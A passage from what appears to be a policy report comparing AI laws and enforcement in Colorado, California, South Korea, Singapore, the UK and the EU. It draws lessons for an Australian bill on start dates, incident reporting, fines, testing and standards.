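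The new law should take effect on 1 January 2027, but it is unclear when Colorado will be able to enforce it. The developer xAI has sued the state, and LawFuel reports that a court has suspended enforcement until 14 days after it rules on the company's request for an injunction. xAI need not file that request until the state finishes writing its detailed rules. A company that began preparing in 2024 has faced two different laws and three start dates, and neither law has been enforced.

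California took a narrower approach. Its frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks that explain, among other things, how they use national and international standards, but it does not require them to follow any particular standard. A developer can so comply with the law by publishing a weak framework, although the state can fine it for failing to follow that framework.

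Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. OpenAI would have met a 15-day deadline for the Medicare incident only if it had discovered the incident on or after 26 August. But the definition of an incident may matter more than the deadline, since the break-in at Hugging Face fell below California's threshold. If Australia copied that threshold, it might get no reports of the near misses that could help prevent disasters.

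### South Korea's law without fines

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026. It covers the labelling of AI-generated content, the safety of the most powerful models, and "high-impact" uses such as loan screening. Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that officials called the safety rules for the most powerful models a world first.

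South Korea's government met its deadline partly by postponing enforcement. It will defer investigations and fines for at least a year in all but exceptional cases, according to the US government's International Trade Administration. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite*, from an association of privacy professionals, quotes official documents that describe the intended effect of this deferral as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* says the government had not prepared enough of the detailed rules and institutions during 2025.

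Neither the EU nor South Korea had finished preparing for its AI law, so the EU postponed its start date, while South Korea kept its date but delayed fines. The Korean approach seems better for rules that companies can already understand, because honest companies begin to comply and officials learn which duties cause trouble. It works badly if companies conclude that they will never be fined.

Even after the grace period, the fines will be small for big developers. Ynet's *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* gives a maximum of 30 million won, about $20,400, for failing to label generative AI. A company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won takes in that much in about 16 minutes.

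South Korea's AI law may require large foreign AI companies to appoint a representative in the country. The thresholds include total revenue of 1 trillion won, AI revenue of 10 billion won or a million daily Korean users. This part of the law is more useful to Australia than some others, because a similar rule would let an Australian regulator contact someone in Australia who was responsible for answering, rather than an office overseas.

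### Singapore and the United Kingdom

Singapore has no general AI law and gives companies testing tools instead. In 2022, its government launched AI Verify, a testing framework with its own software, and later made the software free for anyone to use or modify. Companies can use AI Verify to measure properties such as fairness and robustness, and they also answer questions about their procedures. The resulting report has no ethical pass mark. In 2025, Singapore also ran a pilot that paired companies using generative AI with specialist testing firms.

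Australia could copy Singapore's approach quickly and fairly cheaply. Free software makes it easier for a willing company to be careful, and it would help the retailer, which might not know how to calculate a confidence interval. It does much less about an unwilling company. The retailer could skip the tests, or run them and hide a bad result.

The United Kingdom relies on existing laws and regulators, along with guidance and the work of its AI Security Institute. This approach has produced a public body that can test the most advanced models, which many countries with AI laws lack. The institute's staff could investigate Mythos 5's attack because they were evaluating the model themselves. However, no British law requires developers to give the institute access.

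On 14 September 2026, the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights heavily criticised Britain's approach to ordinary uses of AI. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called the law "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some of the harms, but none coordinates the work, so some victims cannot get redress. The committee had heard about profiling of prisoners that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people, and about software that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

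The Joint Committee on Human Rights also objected that powerful developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. The retailer might sign a contract that makes it responsible for any discrimination, although only the supplier can inspect the training data. The committee believes whoever is best able to prevent a harm should be responsible for it. It wants a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses.

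This criticism applies almost unchanged to Australia, which also relies on existing laws for hiring tools and whose proposed regulator would deal with frontier companies. The committee's report, based on testimony and more than 70 written submissions, is evidence of gaps in protection. It doesn't show how often people are harmed, or that a law like Europe's would reduce the harm.

### Are standards faster?

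The dates of the European and Californian documents allow a rough test of the speed argument.

| Document | Work began | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | Published, July 2024 | 39 months |
| EN 18286, the first harmonised AI standard | Request, May 2023 | Legal effect, October 2026 | 41 months |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Drafting, September 2024 | Published, July 2025 | 10 months |
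| EU law postponing the high-risk duties | Proposal, November 2025 | In force, July 2026 | 8 months |
| California's frontier AI law | Bill introduced, January 2025 | Signed, September 2025 | 9 months |

A standards committee can take longer than a parliament. Europe's first harmonised AI standard covers only quality management, yet it took slightly longer than the whole AI Act. Two legislatures passed shorter laws in less than a year.

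Ministers could fairly reply that these are mostly first versions, and that the advantage of standards comes in updating them. A committee can change one clause without reopening a political fight over the whole law, whereas the European amendment attracted arguments about machinery, staff training and fake nude images. But nobody has yet had to revise a harmonised AI standard, so there is no direct evidence about how long that takes. A revision will also need another consultation and another check by the Commission.

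The code of practice was the quickest detailed document to produce. A small group of experts drafted it, and no committee of national delegates had to approve it by vote. Speed seems to depend mainly on how many people can block a text, and much less on whether it is called a standard. This supports letting Australia's planned regulator update its own tests without waiting for ISO.

Speed also has drawbacks. Some of the people who can delay a document would also notice its mistakes, and companies need time to comply with it. A code that changes every few months suits a developer with a large safety team, but it is hard to follow for a retailer whose head of recruitment must keep up with it alongside other work.

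### What Australia can learn as an importer of AI

| Jurisdiction | Main coverage | Start of main duties | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Banned practices, high-risk uses, general-purpose models | February 2025 to August 2028 | Bans in force; high-risk duties postponed |
| New York City | Hiring and promotion tools | July 2023 | Few published audits; weak inspections |
| California | Largest frontier developers | January 2026 | Hugging Face break-in fell below the reporting threshold |
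| Colorado | Important decisions about consumers | January 2027 | First law repealed; enforcement of both suspended |
| South Korea | High-impact uses, generative AI, powerful models | January 2026 | Most investigations and fines deferred |
| Singapore | Any organisation that wants to test its AI | Voluntary | Free testing tools |
| United Kingdom | Whatever existing laws cover | No general AI duties | Strong public testing; gaps in redress |

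These regimes are too few and too different to rank. New York's law is meant to make hiring fairer and California's is meant to reduce catastrophes, so the low number of bias audits published in New York is weak evidence about California's law. Most of the laws are also less than two years old or have not taken effect. Most importantly, nobody seems to have measured whether New York's law helped applicants. Although only 18 audits were published, there might have been none without the law.

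There is equally little evidence on costs. European lawmakers described the burden as "heavier than expected", but they were explaining a delay they had already decided on. Buying the standards is a small part of the cost. DIN charges from €173.40 for the draft on risk management, so ten documents at that price would cost about €1,700, probably less than a few days of a consultant's time. Most of the expense comes from testing systems, keeping records and preparing for laws that then change.

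Once the European duties apply, Australia could save effort by accepting the evidence that suppliers prepare to meet them, since it is a small market served mostly by foreign developers. The retailer could ask for the same test reports as a European buyer, and the supplier would have little excuse for not having them.

That evidence would be limited because the European rules let suppliers of hiring tools assess their own compliance. Among stand-alone high-risk systems, only biometric ones, such as facial recognition, can require an outside assessor. The supplier might also sell Australians an older version, or one it had tested only on Europeans. An Australian law could deal with these last two problems fairly simply by requiring the test report to name the version and the supplier to run a further test on local applicants.

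The Australian bill should also set a fixed start date for each duty and name a public body to write an interim test if the standard is late. Duties to tell applicants about a tool, keep records and report incidents do not need to wait for JTC 21 or ISO. A limit on bias needs an agreed test, but Australia could introduce the limit with a fixed grace period, during which inspectors would visit retailers and correct mistakes without fining anyone. Given New York's experience, the government should budget for those inspectors before it writes the penalties.
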